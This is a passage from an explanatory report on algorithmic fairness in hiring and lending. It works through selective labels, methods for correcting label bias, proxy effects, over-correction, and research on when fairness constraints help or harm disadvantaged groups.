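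Jin's firm can also hire everyone who passes the cut-off, whereas many employers have a fixed number of jobs and take the highest scorers. In Jin's model both scores rise with θ, so they rank the members of a group in the same order. If the firm had 50 jobs and only disadvantaged applicants, it would hire the same 50 people with either score. Profit could differ only if the two scores ranked members of one group differently against members of the other.

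Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested a score that copies biased evaluators when two groups compete for places. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of up to 2.5 points each, and trained models on the altered scores. When the models chose the top 20 per cent, the share of women fell as the injected bias grew, and was close to zero at the highest level. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because weaker men displaced stronger women. Isley and colleagues did not train an outcome model for comparison, so their experiment cannot show whether one would do better than a model that copies evaluators. But it does show a harm from copying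 prejudice that Jin's single-group model leaves out.

A simulation of hiring gave a similar result. Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database*, generated 5,000 recruitment rounds with five candidates each and trained algorithms on who got the job. In some scenarios the recruiter discriminated, and in others negative stereotypes lowered candidates' test results. Logistic regression, a standard prediction method, picked the best candidate about 97 per cent of the time after training on unbiased choices, but only about 55 per cent of the time in the worst biased cases.

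The decision model does well in Jin's theory partly because the manager judges applicants accurately, but real recruiters may not. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, the applicants recruiters were more likely to select for interview were no more likely to be hired once interviewed, and if anything slightly less likely. Li and colleagues estimate that the firm would have hired 32 per cent of the people their standard model chose for interview, against 10 per cent of those the recruiters chose. Among a small number of workers with later records, that model's scores also tracked job ratings and promotions better than the scores of a model that mimicked recruiters. The recruiters seem to have had so little skill that a decision model had little to copy, and their choices did little to inflate the scores of a model trained on outcomes.

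Profit is also a narrow measure of success, because it leaves out the jobs that rejected applicants lose. The decision model makes zero profit on the disadvantaged group, and it turns away about 150 people in that group who would have done the job well, at no loss to the firm.

### Correcting for the missing applicants

The firm in Jin's model must choose between two unadjusted predictors. As an extension, Jin suggests letting firms choose from a larger set of algorithms, and a selection-corrected predictor is an obvious candidate.

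*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops one approach, in which the programmer limits how much rejected applicants could differ from accepted ones with the same file and works out the range in which the true average must lie. In the original example, the manager accepted a third of the disadvantaged applicants, and they had a success rate of 0.7. If the rejected two-thirds would have done worse by δ, the average for all disadvantaged applicants is 0.7 − (2/3)δ, which falls below the firm's cut-off of 0.65 once δ exceeds 0.075. The true δ is 0.3, so even a firm that greatly underestimated the difference would know not to hire.

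In the case with the certain successes, the average is 1 − (2/3)δ, and hiring is profitable unless δ exceeds 0.525. The true δ is 0.45, so hiring is profitable. A firm with a good estimate of δ would therefore make the profitable choice in both cases, whereas each of Jin's models gets one of them wrong.

It is hard to find a believable limit for δ. Rambachan and colleagues suggest using a related outcome that is available for everyone, such as defaults on other loans, or comparing decision-makers who received cases at random. When they tried the method on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank, changing the assumed limits substantially changed which applicants counted as high risks. If they had ignored hidden differences, they would have concluded that the benchmark credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes, but that conclusion also depended on the assumption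 about rejected applicants.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, count one algorithm as better than another if it makes no more errors for either group, has no larger gap in acceptance rates, and improves on at least one of these measures. One of their methods gives exact estimates but assumes that selection reveals nothing about outcomes beyond what the file shows, an assumption that the manager's interviews break. Their other method allows any pattern of selection. It checks whether there is any possible set of missing outcomes under which no algorithm would be better than the existing one. If there is not, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups, with no larger gap, whatever the missing outcomes are.

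Their algorithms do not use group membership directly, but the same reasoning shows that the firm in the worked example can learn little from its files alone. If the firm assumes nothing about the people the manager rejected, the true success rate could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.90 for the disadvantaged group and from 0.40 to 0.73 for the advantaged group. Depending on where the true rates fall within these ranges, the most accurate policy could be to hire only the disadvantaged group, as the outcome model recommends, or only the advantaged group, as the decision model recommends.

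## How designers build a score that favours a disadvantaged group

To make a score favour a disadvantaged group, a designer can change the training data, the training process, or the way the firm turns scores into decisions. Defrance, Bied and colleagues say in *BiMi Sheets* (2025) that researchers have proposed hundreds of methods, and they describe 24 existing programs in a standard format. Many of these programs aim for parity, meaning equal acceptance rates across groups. They favour a group only in the sense that they accept more of its members than an unadjusted predictor would.

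### Before training: changing the records

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) explains two methods using an example of ten job applicants. Four of the five men got the job but only two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. Without adjustment, a model trained to predict these past hiring decisions would tend to copy the gap.

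The first method is relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging". The designer trains an ordinary model on the file and uses it to score everyone in it. The highest-scoring rejected woman has 0.40, and the lowest-scoring accepted man has 0.69. The designer changes her label to "accepted" and his to "rejected", so that three of five in each group now count as accepted, and trains the final model on the altered file. The number of swaps needed is

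gap × women × men / all applicants = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1

Kamiran and Calders pick borderline people because changing their labels should cost the least accuracy.

Reweighting leaves the labels unchanged but makes some records count for more. Half the applicants are women and 60 per cent of applicants got the job, so if sex and success were unrelated, successful women would make up 30 per cent of the file. They actually make up 20 per cent, so each successful woman gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. By the same calculation, each rejected woman gets a weight of 0.67, each successful man 0.75 and each rejected man 2. The weighted acceptance rate is then 60 per cent for both sexes. If the training software cannot handle weights, the designer can duplicate some records and drop others in the same proportions.

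Neither method requires the firm to know a new applicant's sex. But equal rates in the training data do not guarantee equal rates among new applicants, because the model may still rely on features that differ between men and women.

A third method changes the features. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, rank applicants within their own group and replace each recorded value with a middle value for that rank across the groups. In their invented example, women's scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. Everyone keeps the same rank within the group, but the new score can't be used to tell which group a person belongs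 to. The designer can also close only part of the gap. Closing half of it would give the man 562.5 and the woman 687.5. Defrance and colleagues' summary wrongly describes the method as changing labels, which Feldman and colleagues deliberately leave as they are.

*How Algorithms Can Fight Bias Instead of Entrench It*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes a cruder version. If a group scores 20 per cent lower on a test, the designer divides its members' results by 0.8. Isley and colleagues' rubric embeddings (2026) also work on the features. They represent each application through an interpretable rubric, which is meant to reduce the influence of biased labels.

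### During training: a constraint or a penalty

An ordinary trainer looks for the formula that best fits the recorded labels. A fairness constraint rules out some of the formulas it could otherwise choose. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, limit the covariance between group membership and an applicant's distance from the cut-off. The trainer minimises its usual measure of error, subject to

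| (1/*N*) Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*) *d*(*xᵢ*) | ≤ ε

Here *N* is the number of past applicants, *zᵢ* is 1 if applicant *i* belongs to the disadvantaged group and 0 otherwise, *z̄* is the average of *z*, and *d*(*xᵢ*) is how far applicant *i* is above or below the cut-off. The designer chooses ε, and a very large ε gives the unadjusted predictor.

With two groups, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between their average distances, where *p* is the disadvantaged group's share of applicants. If the groups are the same size and the disadvantaged group averages 2 points lower, the covariance is 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5. Setting ε at 0.1 would limit the difference to 0.4 points. Training meets this limit by shifting weight from features more common in the advantaged group to features more common in the disadvantaged one.

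Two groups can have the same average distance from the cut-off but different acceptance rates. For example, one group might have a few outstanding members and many just below the cut-off, while most members of the other pass. Designers accept this imprecision because the covariance changes smoothly as the formula changes, whereas an acceptance rate is hard to optimise because it jumps whenever somebody crosses the cut-off.

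A penalty is a softer version of the same idea. The trainer minimises

error + λ × dependence between score and group

and a larger λ makes it give up more accuracy for less dependence. In a program called Prejudice Remover, which Defrance and colleagues describe, the dependence is the mutual information between group and prediction, a quantity that is zero when the prediction reveals nothing about the group. Another approach, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to guess the group from the first model's predictions, and trains the first model to be accurate while making those guesses fail.

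### After training: changing who passes

The simplest methods keep the unadjusted score and change how the firm uses it. A designer can add bonus points to a group's scores or give the group a lower cut-off. These are equivalent, since a bonus of 4 with a cut-off of 71 accepts exactly the same people as a cut-off of 67 without a bonus.

Behavioral Scientist describes a less obvious form of bonus. The designer includes group membership in the formula during training, then scores everyone as if they belonged to the advantaged group. In a formula that simply adds up points, this gives every disadvantaged applicant the same number of extra points.

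But these points can be negative. In the earlier worked example, where the outcome model overrated the disadvantaged group, scoring everyone as advantaged would cut that group's score from 0.7 to 0.6, and reweighting the hires would cut it to 0.63. With the decision model, scoring everyone as advantaged would raise the group's score from 1/3 to 2/3. A designer who hasn't checked which kind of label the model predicts could therefore take points from the group they mean to help.

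A quota gives a group a fixed number of places instead of a fixed number of points. Defrance and colleagues describe a re-ranking method that its inventors applied to LinkedIn's search for job candidates. The designer sets a target share for each group, and the program fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the best remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum. With a target of 30 per cent, a list of ten includes three people from the group, and the first five places include one or two. The size of the advantage depends on who applies. The quota may change nothing in a year with many strong disadvantaged applicants, but it may be worth many points in a year with few.

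Reject option classification changes only the decisions in a band around the cut-off. In statistics, a reject option lets a classifier decline to make a prediction, at a fixed penalty, when it is too unsure, and *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) uses the term in this sense. In the fairness version, the program decides the unsure cases by applicants' group. The software package *fairmodels* (2021) gives an example with a cut-off of 0.6 and a band from 0.5 to 0.7. A disadvantaged applicant at 0.55 moves to 0.65 and passes, while an advantaged applicant at 0.65 moves to 0.55 and fails.

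This method accepts the same people as separate cut-offs of 0.5 for the disadvantaged group and 0.7 for the advantaged group. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) gives another version, based on weighting errors. The designer picks a number *t* above one half and gives two errors, rejecting a good disadvantaged applicant and accepting a bad advantaged one, *t*/(1 − *t*) times the weight of the opposite errors. With *t* = 0.6 they get 1.5 times the weight, and minimising the expected weighted error again produces two cut-offs, 0.4 for the disadvantaged group and 0.6 for the advantaged group.

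The moved scores are also unreliable for ranking applicants. Each score crosses the 0.60 cut-off but stays the same distance from it, so a disadvantaged applicant at 0.51 moves to 0.69, while one at 0.59 moves only to 0.61. A firm that hired from the top of the new list would take the applicant with the lower original score first.

The methods differ in what the designer has to know and what he controls.

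| Method | Group of past applicants | Group of new applicants | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling or reweighting | Needed | Not needed | Gap left in the training records |
| Rescaling features | Needed | Needed | Share of the gap to close |
| Constraint or penalty | Needed | Not needed | ε or λ |
| Bonus points or separate cut-offs | Only to estimate the size | Needed | Number of points |
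| Quota | Not needed | Needed | Share of places |
| Reject option | Only to choose the band | Needed | Width of the band |

### Reaching parity through proxies

Methods that do not need a new applicant's group appeal to firms that must not, or would rather not, consider group membership in their decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that such methods have a hidden drawback. If a model does not use applicants' sex, it can accept more women only by rewarding features that women tend to have. This may hurt women who lack those features and help men who have them.

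Lipton and colleagues simulated a firm that had always hired on work experience alone. Among 2,000 invented applicants, men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. They trained a model using Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint. The model nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates, partly by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected. Lipton and colleagues found the same kind of reshuffling when they tested real graduate applications after adding discrimination to the records.

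They also prove that separate cut-offs are at least as accurate as any group-blind rule that accepts the same share of each group, because any departure from the cut-offs means replacing a stronger applicant with a weaker one from the same group. Suppose a rule must accept two of four women, whose chances of doing well are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. A cut-off for women accepts the first two, for an expected 1.4 successes. A group-blind rule that accepts the third woman instead of the second because of her hair gets an expected 1.3.

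The loss disappears if the other features identify the group perfectly, because the model can then infer who is a woman and in effect apply separate cut-offs to women and men. Lipton and colleagues point out that this gives designers a reason to add features that predict the group but are irrelevant to the job. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the argument to incentives. A constrained admissions model for computer science might reach parity by favouring applicants to sub-fields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A woman who wanted to study machine learning would then be worse off.

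Some firms may be unable to use an applicant's group when making a decision. Kamiran and Calders acknowledged in 2012 that the best trade-offs between accuracy and parity come from rules that use the group at that point. They developed their methods for firms that cannot use such rules, and treated the rules' performance as an upper limit to approach. Whether the law treats the two approaches differently is a separate question.

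A stronger answer is that the proof measures accuracy against the recorded labels. If those are biased, the order within the group may be wrong, and a proxy may identify who was wronged. Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, recall that Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Suppose a firm's past recruiters took 8 points off only those women whose CVs mentioned a women's college. If half the women had such a CV, the average penalty would be 4 points, and a flat bonus of 4 would give half of them too little and the other half too much. Adding 8 points only to the CVs that mentioned the college would correct the penalty for every woman. This argument doesn't apply to the long-haired men, since hair length had no part in the old decisions. Proxies are defensible where they track the bias, but a parity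 constraint doesn't distinguish those proxies from others.

### How large the adjustment should be

Suppose past bias takes 4 points off each disadvantaged applicant's record. A is advantaged, and B and C are disadvantaged.

| | Merits | Recorded | With 4 added | With 8 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| B | 74 | 70 | 74 | 78 |
| C | 70 | 66 | 70 | 74 |

The recorded scores wrongly put A ahead of B. Adding 4 points to B's and C's scores ranks all three correctly. Adding 8 puts C above A, although A is the better applicant. This is over-correction, an adjustment larger than the bias it was meant to offset.

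Any bonus between 2 and 6 points gives the right order here, so an over-correction of one point would do no harm. With more applicants, the designer has less room for error, because two of them are likely to be within a point of each other.

How much the size of the bonus matters also depends on the number of jobs. If the firm has one job and uses the recorded scores, it hires A when it should hire B, and either bonus corrects this. If it has two jobs, it already hires the right people, A and B, using the recorded scores. It still hires them with a bonus of 4, but a bonus of 8 overcorrects and the firm hires B and C, which is worse than using no bonus.

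Methods that aim at parity set the size of the adjustment by closing the whole gap between the groups, which is correct only if the whole gap comes from bias. If disadvantaged applicants' recorded scores average 6 points lower and only 4 of those points come from bias, closing the gap over-corrects by 2 points. Behavioral Scientist argues that calibrating to a neutral point gives no group an advantage beyond removing the bias, but this too is true only if the groups are really equal. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reports that professional standards for employment testing reject equal group outcomes as a definition of fairness, because a test may be measuring real differences in qualifications.

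Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders argue in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* that removing every difference between groups can unfairly favour one of them, since other facts, such as education, may explain part of the difference. Suppose a firm hires 60 per cent of graduates and 20 per cent of non-graduates, whatever their sex. If three-quarters of the men and one-quarter of the women have degrees, it hires 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. To close that gap, a designer would have to treat women better than men with the same education.

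Some designers would want to favour women, perhaps because women had been kept out of universities. This aim differs from correcting the record and requires a different number of points. *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* (2019) treats the two aims separately. Its test of equal opportunity compares the decision on an applicant with the decision on someone of the other sex with the same test score. Its criterion for affirmative action is meant to correct for historical disadvantages that a person's sex may have caused.

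### Estimating the bias

A firm can estimate how far the record understates disadvantaged workers by comparing job performance across the two groups. If disadvantaged workers with a recorded 70 perform as well as advantaged workers with a recorded 74, the record is probably 4 points too low. But the firm can compare only the people it hired, and the manager held the two groups to different standards. In the worked example, the hires' success rates of 0.7 and 0.6 would suggest that the file understates the disadvantaged group by 0.1, although the two groups were equally good. Adding a bonus of that size to an outcome model that already overrates the group would make the error larger.

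Salem and colleagues note that the missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a correction worked. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) presents a method for choosing university admission policies that weighs how well admitted students perform against how similar the groups' selection rates are. The selection rates cover everyone who applied, but the performance data leave out rejected applicants.

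A firm can get better evidence by hiring some applicants at random, as Chien and colleagues suggest, or by finding an outcome that exists for everyone. It can also give evaluators identical files under different names. Salem and colleagues mention a study in which science faculty's assessments of résumés varied with the student's gender. This kind of experiment needs no outcomes, so it avoids the problem of selective labels. But it measures only the evaluators' bias and would miss any earlier effect of a poor school or an unfair exam on the file.

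The designer also has to know what form the bias takes. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) model label bias as a chance that a person's label gets changed, depending on the person's group and true label. Suppose a boss records a quarter of the disadvantaged group's good workers as failures. A file with a true success rate of 0.8 will then show 0.6, and a file with a true rate of 0.4 will show 0.3. The first file loses 0.2 and the second loses 0.1, so no fixed bonus can correct both, but dividing each recorded rate by 0.75 does. Favier and colleagues also warn that relabelling the wrong people can move the data further from the truth, even as the gap between groups closes.

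One model of selection bias multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every applicant in a group, which would be easy to undo. But it assumes that, among applicants in the same group with the same outcome, what is in an applicant's file doesn't affect who gets into the data. That assumption fails when a manager weighs the file together with the interview.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, propose a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measurements that a designer can take from the training data alone. To measure proxies, for instance, they test how accurately a model can predict the group from the other features. In their experiments, label bias combined with proxies did more harm than having too few records from the group. A profile like this can help a designer choose a method, but it cannot determine the size of the bias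 by itself, because biased records and a real difference between groups can produce exactly the same data. Distinguishing between the two requires outside evidence or an assumption.

### Flags and partial rankings

*An algorithmic framework for positive action* (Thomas, Zilka and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design that is meant to avoid committing the firm to a fixed preference. It gives each candidate one of three results: accept, reject, or flag as a positive action candidate. Positive action is voluntary, so the employer decides whether to act on a flag.

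Thomas and colleagues assign the results using counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues defined in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision is fair to a person in this sense if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. In the points example, this comparison could yield three results. With a cut-off of 71, A passes. B fails with 70 but would have scored 74 as a member of the advantaged group, so B gets a flag. C fails with 66 and would still have failed with 70. Unlike a flat bonus, the flag identifies the applicants for whom the bias made a difference. But the designer must already know that the bias is 4 points to work out that B would have scored 74. A designer who believed it was 8 would flag C as well.

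*The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) considers whether hiring a woman with a score of 0.90 over a man with 0.92 would count as positive action. If the scores are accurate only to within 0.05, he may not be the better candidate. Salem, Desai and Gupta base their design on this observation. They develop the design for lawyers in *Using Algorithms to Tame Discrimination* (Desai, Gupta and Salem, 2023), where they present it as a way to account for bias and uncertainty without quotas.

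Salem and colleagues give an example in which a firm has two interviews to offer and three candidates with scores of 82, 68 and 67, each accurate to within 3 points. Picking the top two scores would always leave out the third candidate, who has a good chance of being better than the second. Salem and colleagues therefore replace each score with a range and rank one person above another only if their ranges do not overlap. The first candidate's range, 79 to 85, does not overlap the others, so that candidate ranks first. The second and third candidates' ranges, 65 to 71 and 64 to 70, do overlap, so neither ranks above the other and the firm can draw lots between them.

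In the full procedure, the firm collects its past hiring data, estimates how uncertain and how biased the scores are, builds the partial ranking, adapts its selection rule to use that ranking, and documents everything for an audit. The firm then normally prefers candidates who are not ranked below anyone, and picks between candidates at random when the ranking doesn't order them.

The idea is roughly to treat close scores as ties, but unlike ordinary ties, these don't always carry over from one pair to the next. With the same margin of error, a 70 can be too close to a 66 to rank above it, and the 66 too close to a 62, yet the 70 still ranks above the 62.

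A partial ranking can favour a group whose score ranges are wider, as they may be if the model was trained on few of the group's members. Salem and colleagues describe a nonbinary candidate, Max, whose range is 80 to 90, and a man, Adam, whose range is 85 to 87. Max's midpoint is lower, but because the ranges overlap, Max gets an even chance in a draw. The same width would hurt a stronger candidate with a range of 88 to 98, who would beat a rival at 90 to 92 on midpoints but would have to draw lots under a partial ranking.

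Ranges also discard information when a whole group shares the same error. Suppose the firm in the points example knows only that the bias is between 0 and 8 points. B's range is then 70 to 78 and C's is 66 to 74. These ranges overlap, but B is 4 points better than C whatever the size of the bias. A sensible designer would keep B above C and leave only A's position open. If the firm had two jobs to fill, it would then choose A and B, the right pair, without having to decide how large the bias is.

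It still needs believable limits for the range, which selective labels make hard to find.

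## Theory: when favouring a group helps or harms its members

A designer who favours a group usually wants to help its members, but can harm them instead. The adjusted rule may accept fewer of them, or it may accept people who end up worse off as a result, such as borrowers who then default. Employers may also think less of graduates whom a college admitted on easier terms.

Whether a group gains depends partly on how welfare is measured. Hu and Chen's *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) uses the share of a group's members that the firm accepts, so every acceptance counts as an equal gain. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses the average change in members' credit scores, so a loan can count as a harm. An outcome is Pareto-dominated if another available option leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. This literature usually applies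 that test to whole groups, judged by their averages, and Hu and Chen also count the firm.

### Tighter constraints that leave everyone worse off

Hu and Chen study Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, which the designer tightens by lowering its limit, ε. They apply it to a support vector machine, a standard method that tries to separate accepted and rejected cases by a wide margin. The resulting formula is group-blind.

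They prove that whenever the constraint affects the formula, the designer can tighten the constraint slightly without changing any decisions. The formula then fits the data worse and nobody gains. They also prove that tightening the constraint can make the firm and both groups worse off.

To illustrate, suppose the file records only whether an applicant has a licence. There are ten past applicants, five from each group. Three of the advantaged applicants and one of the disadvantaged had licences. These four did well and the other six did badly. The trainer chooses one score for applicants with a licence and one for those without, and the firm accepts anyone who scores above zero. The trainer aims to give everyone who did well at least 1 and everyone who did badly at most −1, and adds up the amounts by which scores miss these targets.

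In this case the covariance is a tenth of the difference between the two scores. With ε at 0.2, the difference can be 2, which is as large as the trainer needs. With a smaller ε, the scores must be closer together. Because failures outnumber successes, the trainer keeps the six unlicensed applicants at −1 and lowers the scores of the other four.

| ε | Score with licence | Score without | Advantaged accepted | Disadvantaged accepted |
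|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | −1 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | −1 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The last row has no gap between the groups because the firm rejects everybody, including four people who would have done well. The constraint limits the gap between the groups' scores, but the trainer decides whether to close it by raising some people's scores or lowering others'.

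The same tightening would instead have led the firm to accept everyone if six of the ten had held licences and done well, four of them advantaged and two disadvantaged. Hu and Chen's theorem therefore shows that tightening can do harm, but how often it does is an empirical question. They found such harm in the Adult dataset, a set of US census records often used to test such methods. As they varied ε, the acceptance rates of men and women rose and fell irregularly, and looser settings dominated some of the tighter ones.

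Hu and Chen acknowledge that counting acceptances leaves out some reasons to limit inequality. Someone who values equality for its own sake might accept a small loss to everyone, but it is harder to see why anyone would choose the last row of the table.

### Loans that lower credit scores

In Liu and colleagues' model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default. They use a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150 in their simulations. For someone whose chance of repaying is ρ, the expected change is

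75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

which is positive only if ρ is above 2/3. Suppose a bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. It lends only to people whose ρ is above 0.8, so it turns away some borrowers whom a loan would help.

Suppose the disadvantaged group divides into five equal bands, with repayment chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and everyone in the advantaged group has a chance of 0.9. Left alone, the bank lends to all of the advantaged group and the top fifth of the disadvantaged group. A regulator then requires it to lend to the same share of each group. The bank chooses the share that costs it least, which depends on how large the disadvantaged group is.

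| Common lending rate | Repayment chance in the last band added | Average score change, disadvantaged group | Disadvantaged share of population at which the bank picks this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +10.5 | Over 1/2 |
| 40% | 0.7 | +12.0 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | +9.0 | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| 80% | 0.5 | +1.5 | 1/5 to 1/4 |
| 100% | 0.4 | −10.5 | Under 1/5 |

For example, the bank expects to lose 2 on each person in the bottom band, and it would give up 0.5 in profit on each advantaged borrower it refused. If the advantaged group is more than four times as large as the disadvantaged group, lending to everybody is the cheaper way to comply.

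Without the rule, the disadvantaged group's average score rises by 10.5 points. The rule helps the group if it raises the group's lending rate to 40 per cent. At 60 or 80 per cent the average still rises, but by less than it would without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 100 per cent the average falls, which they call active harm. If the disadvantaged group is the majority, the bank complies by cutting its lending to the advantaged group from 100 to 20 per cent. The disadvantaged group gains nothing from the rule, while the advantaged group and the bank lose, so the outcome is Pareto-dominated.

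A rise and fall like the one in the third column occurs whenever people with higher scores gain more from a loan and those with the lowest scores lose by it. Liu and colleagues also prove that a bank that simply maximises profit never does active harm, provided it is at least as cautious as its borrowers' interests require and knows their true chances of repaying.

Bias reversal breaks the second assumption. In the earlier worked example, the outcome model scored the disadvantaged group at 0.7 when the true figure was 0.5. A bank with a cut-off of 0.68 would lend to the whole group, expecting their credit scores to rise by an average of 7.5 points. The scores would instead fall by an average of 37.5 points.

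Extra lending is safer if the bank underestimates the group's chance of repaying. Suppose each band's true chance of repaying is 0.1 higher than the bank believes. Lending to the whole disadvantaged group would then raise its average by 12 points instead of lowering it by 10.5, though lending to the top band alone would raise it by 15. Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of measurement error strengthens the case for fairness constraints.

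They also ran a simulation using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, in which Black borrowers made up 18 per cent of the population. When a default cost the bank four times what it gained from a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered Black borrowers' average score. When a default cost ten times the gain, the bank lent so cautiously that equal rates did not lower it. The repayment data are real, but the 75-point rise in a borrower's score after repayment and the 150-point fall after default are assumptions. The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that refusal does not harm the applicant. Credit scores are also a narrow measure of welfare, since a borrower who later defaults may still have been better off with a car bought with the loan.

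If a regulator knows how loans affect people, Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average gain, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the table, this means lending to 40 per cent if the bank will give up all its profit on the group. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed a training algorithm that lets the designer set a maximum probability of returning a model that breaks a requirement on later effects.

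The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the approach that this algorithm and similar ones share. They learn a first rule from past data, estimate its later effects by reweighting records of what happened to people, and use the estimate to improve the rule. The reweighting needs records of people like those the new rule would accept, so it cannot estimate the effects of lending to the bottom band if no bank has ever done so.

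### When equalising welfare protects the group

A regulator could choose targets other than equal lending rates. One is equal opportunity, which requires the bank to lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay. This is often more cautious, but Liu and colleagues show that neither target is always better for the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to a disadvantaged group that is very unequal internally.

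*Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example with two groups of 210 people. In the disadvantaged group, 70 are certain to repay a loan and 140 are certain to default. In the advantaged group, 140 have a 3/4 chance of repaying and 70 have a 1/4 chance. The bank gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 2/3. These are 70 people in the disadvantaged group and 140 in the advantaged group.

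All the good borrowers in the disadvantaged group now have loans, against 6/7 of those in the advantaged group, so the disadvantaged group is ahead on the equal-opportunity measure. The bank could comply with equal opportunity by lending to the other 70 advantaged people, at an expected loss of 87.5. Turning away 10 disadvantaged people who were certain to repay is cheaper, because the bank gives up only 10 in profit. The disadvantaged group's lending rate then falls from 1/3 to 2/7, and the advantaged group gains nothing.

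The regulator's mistake was to use a measure of welfare that identified the wrong group as worse off. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if the measure identifies the group that is really worse off, requiring equal welfare cannot hurt that group. The bank's profit from each group falls steadily as lending moves away from the level the bank would choose freely. The most profitable common level therefore lies between the two groups' starting levels, so the lower one rises or stays the same. Everyone in the disadvantaged group who would have received a loan without the requirement also still receives one.

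A regulator can check the condition without knowing people's interests exactly. If its estimates of what a loan is worth are within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, they correctly show which group has the higher welfare whenever one group's estimated welfare is more than 1.5², or 2.25, times the other's.

This result is compatible with Hu and Chen's because the assumptions differ. Ben-Porat and colleagues' bank knows everyone's chance of repaying and can use group membership, whereas Hu and Chen's trainer has to fit one formula to both groups. Ben-Porat and colleagues also show that forbidding a bank to use group membership can lead it to lend to nobody.

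The theorem also assumes that applicants benefit from a loan on average, since otherwise they would not apply. Ben-Porat and colleagues write that negative benefits would not change their results, but the table of lending rates is a counterexample. The same group is disadvantaged in both the number of loans and the change in credit scores, yet equal lending rates can lower its average score. So the guarantee is strong for jobs or university places that people are glad to have, but weak for loans they may be unable to repay.

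### Choosing the weights

A fairness constraint also contains a hidden judgement about whose gains matter. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), each applicant has an expected profit *p* and a welfare score *w*, and the firm accepts the applicant if

(1 − α)*p* + α*w* ≥ 0

where α is the weight on welfare. Rolf and colleagues prove that a firm maximising profit under an equal-rates constraint makes the same decisions as a firm using this formula with suitable welfare scores. The scores are zero or positive for everyone in the disadvantaged group and zero or negative for everyone in the advantaged group. A tighter constraint corresponds to a larger α.

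Writing the constraint this way makes it easier to criticise. At a 60 per cent lending rate, the bank lends to people on whom it expects to lose 1, so the rule treats a loan to them as having a social benefit of at least 1. On Liu and colleagues' figures, those loans lower the borrowers' credit scores by an average of 15 points. The rule's negative scores are equally hard to defend, because they count a good loan to an advantaged person as a social harm. They are also why a policy can be "optimal" in this sense and still be Pareto-dominated.

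Rolf and colleagues would rather have designers estimate each person's welfare gain and openly state how much weight it gets. The estimates have to be reasonably good. In one of their tests, on choosing abalone to harvest sustainably, a model with only 16 training examples predicted welfare so badly that giving its predictions any weight reduced welfare. Hu and Chen show that some set of weights will justify almost any pattern of decisions, as long as the number of acceptances is fixed, so finding such weights is no defence of a policy.

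In *Fair Policy Targeting* (Viviano and Bradic, 2020), the policymaker first discards every policy that is Pareto-dominated in terms of the two groups' average gains, then picks the fairest of those left. She doesn't have to specify the groups' weights in advance.

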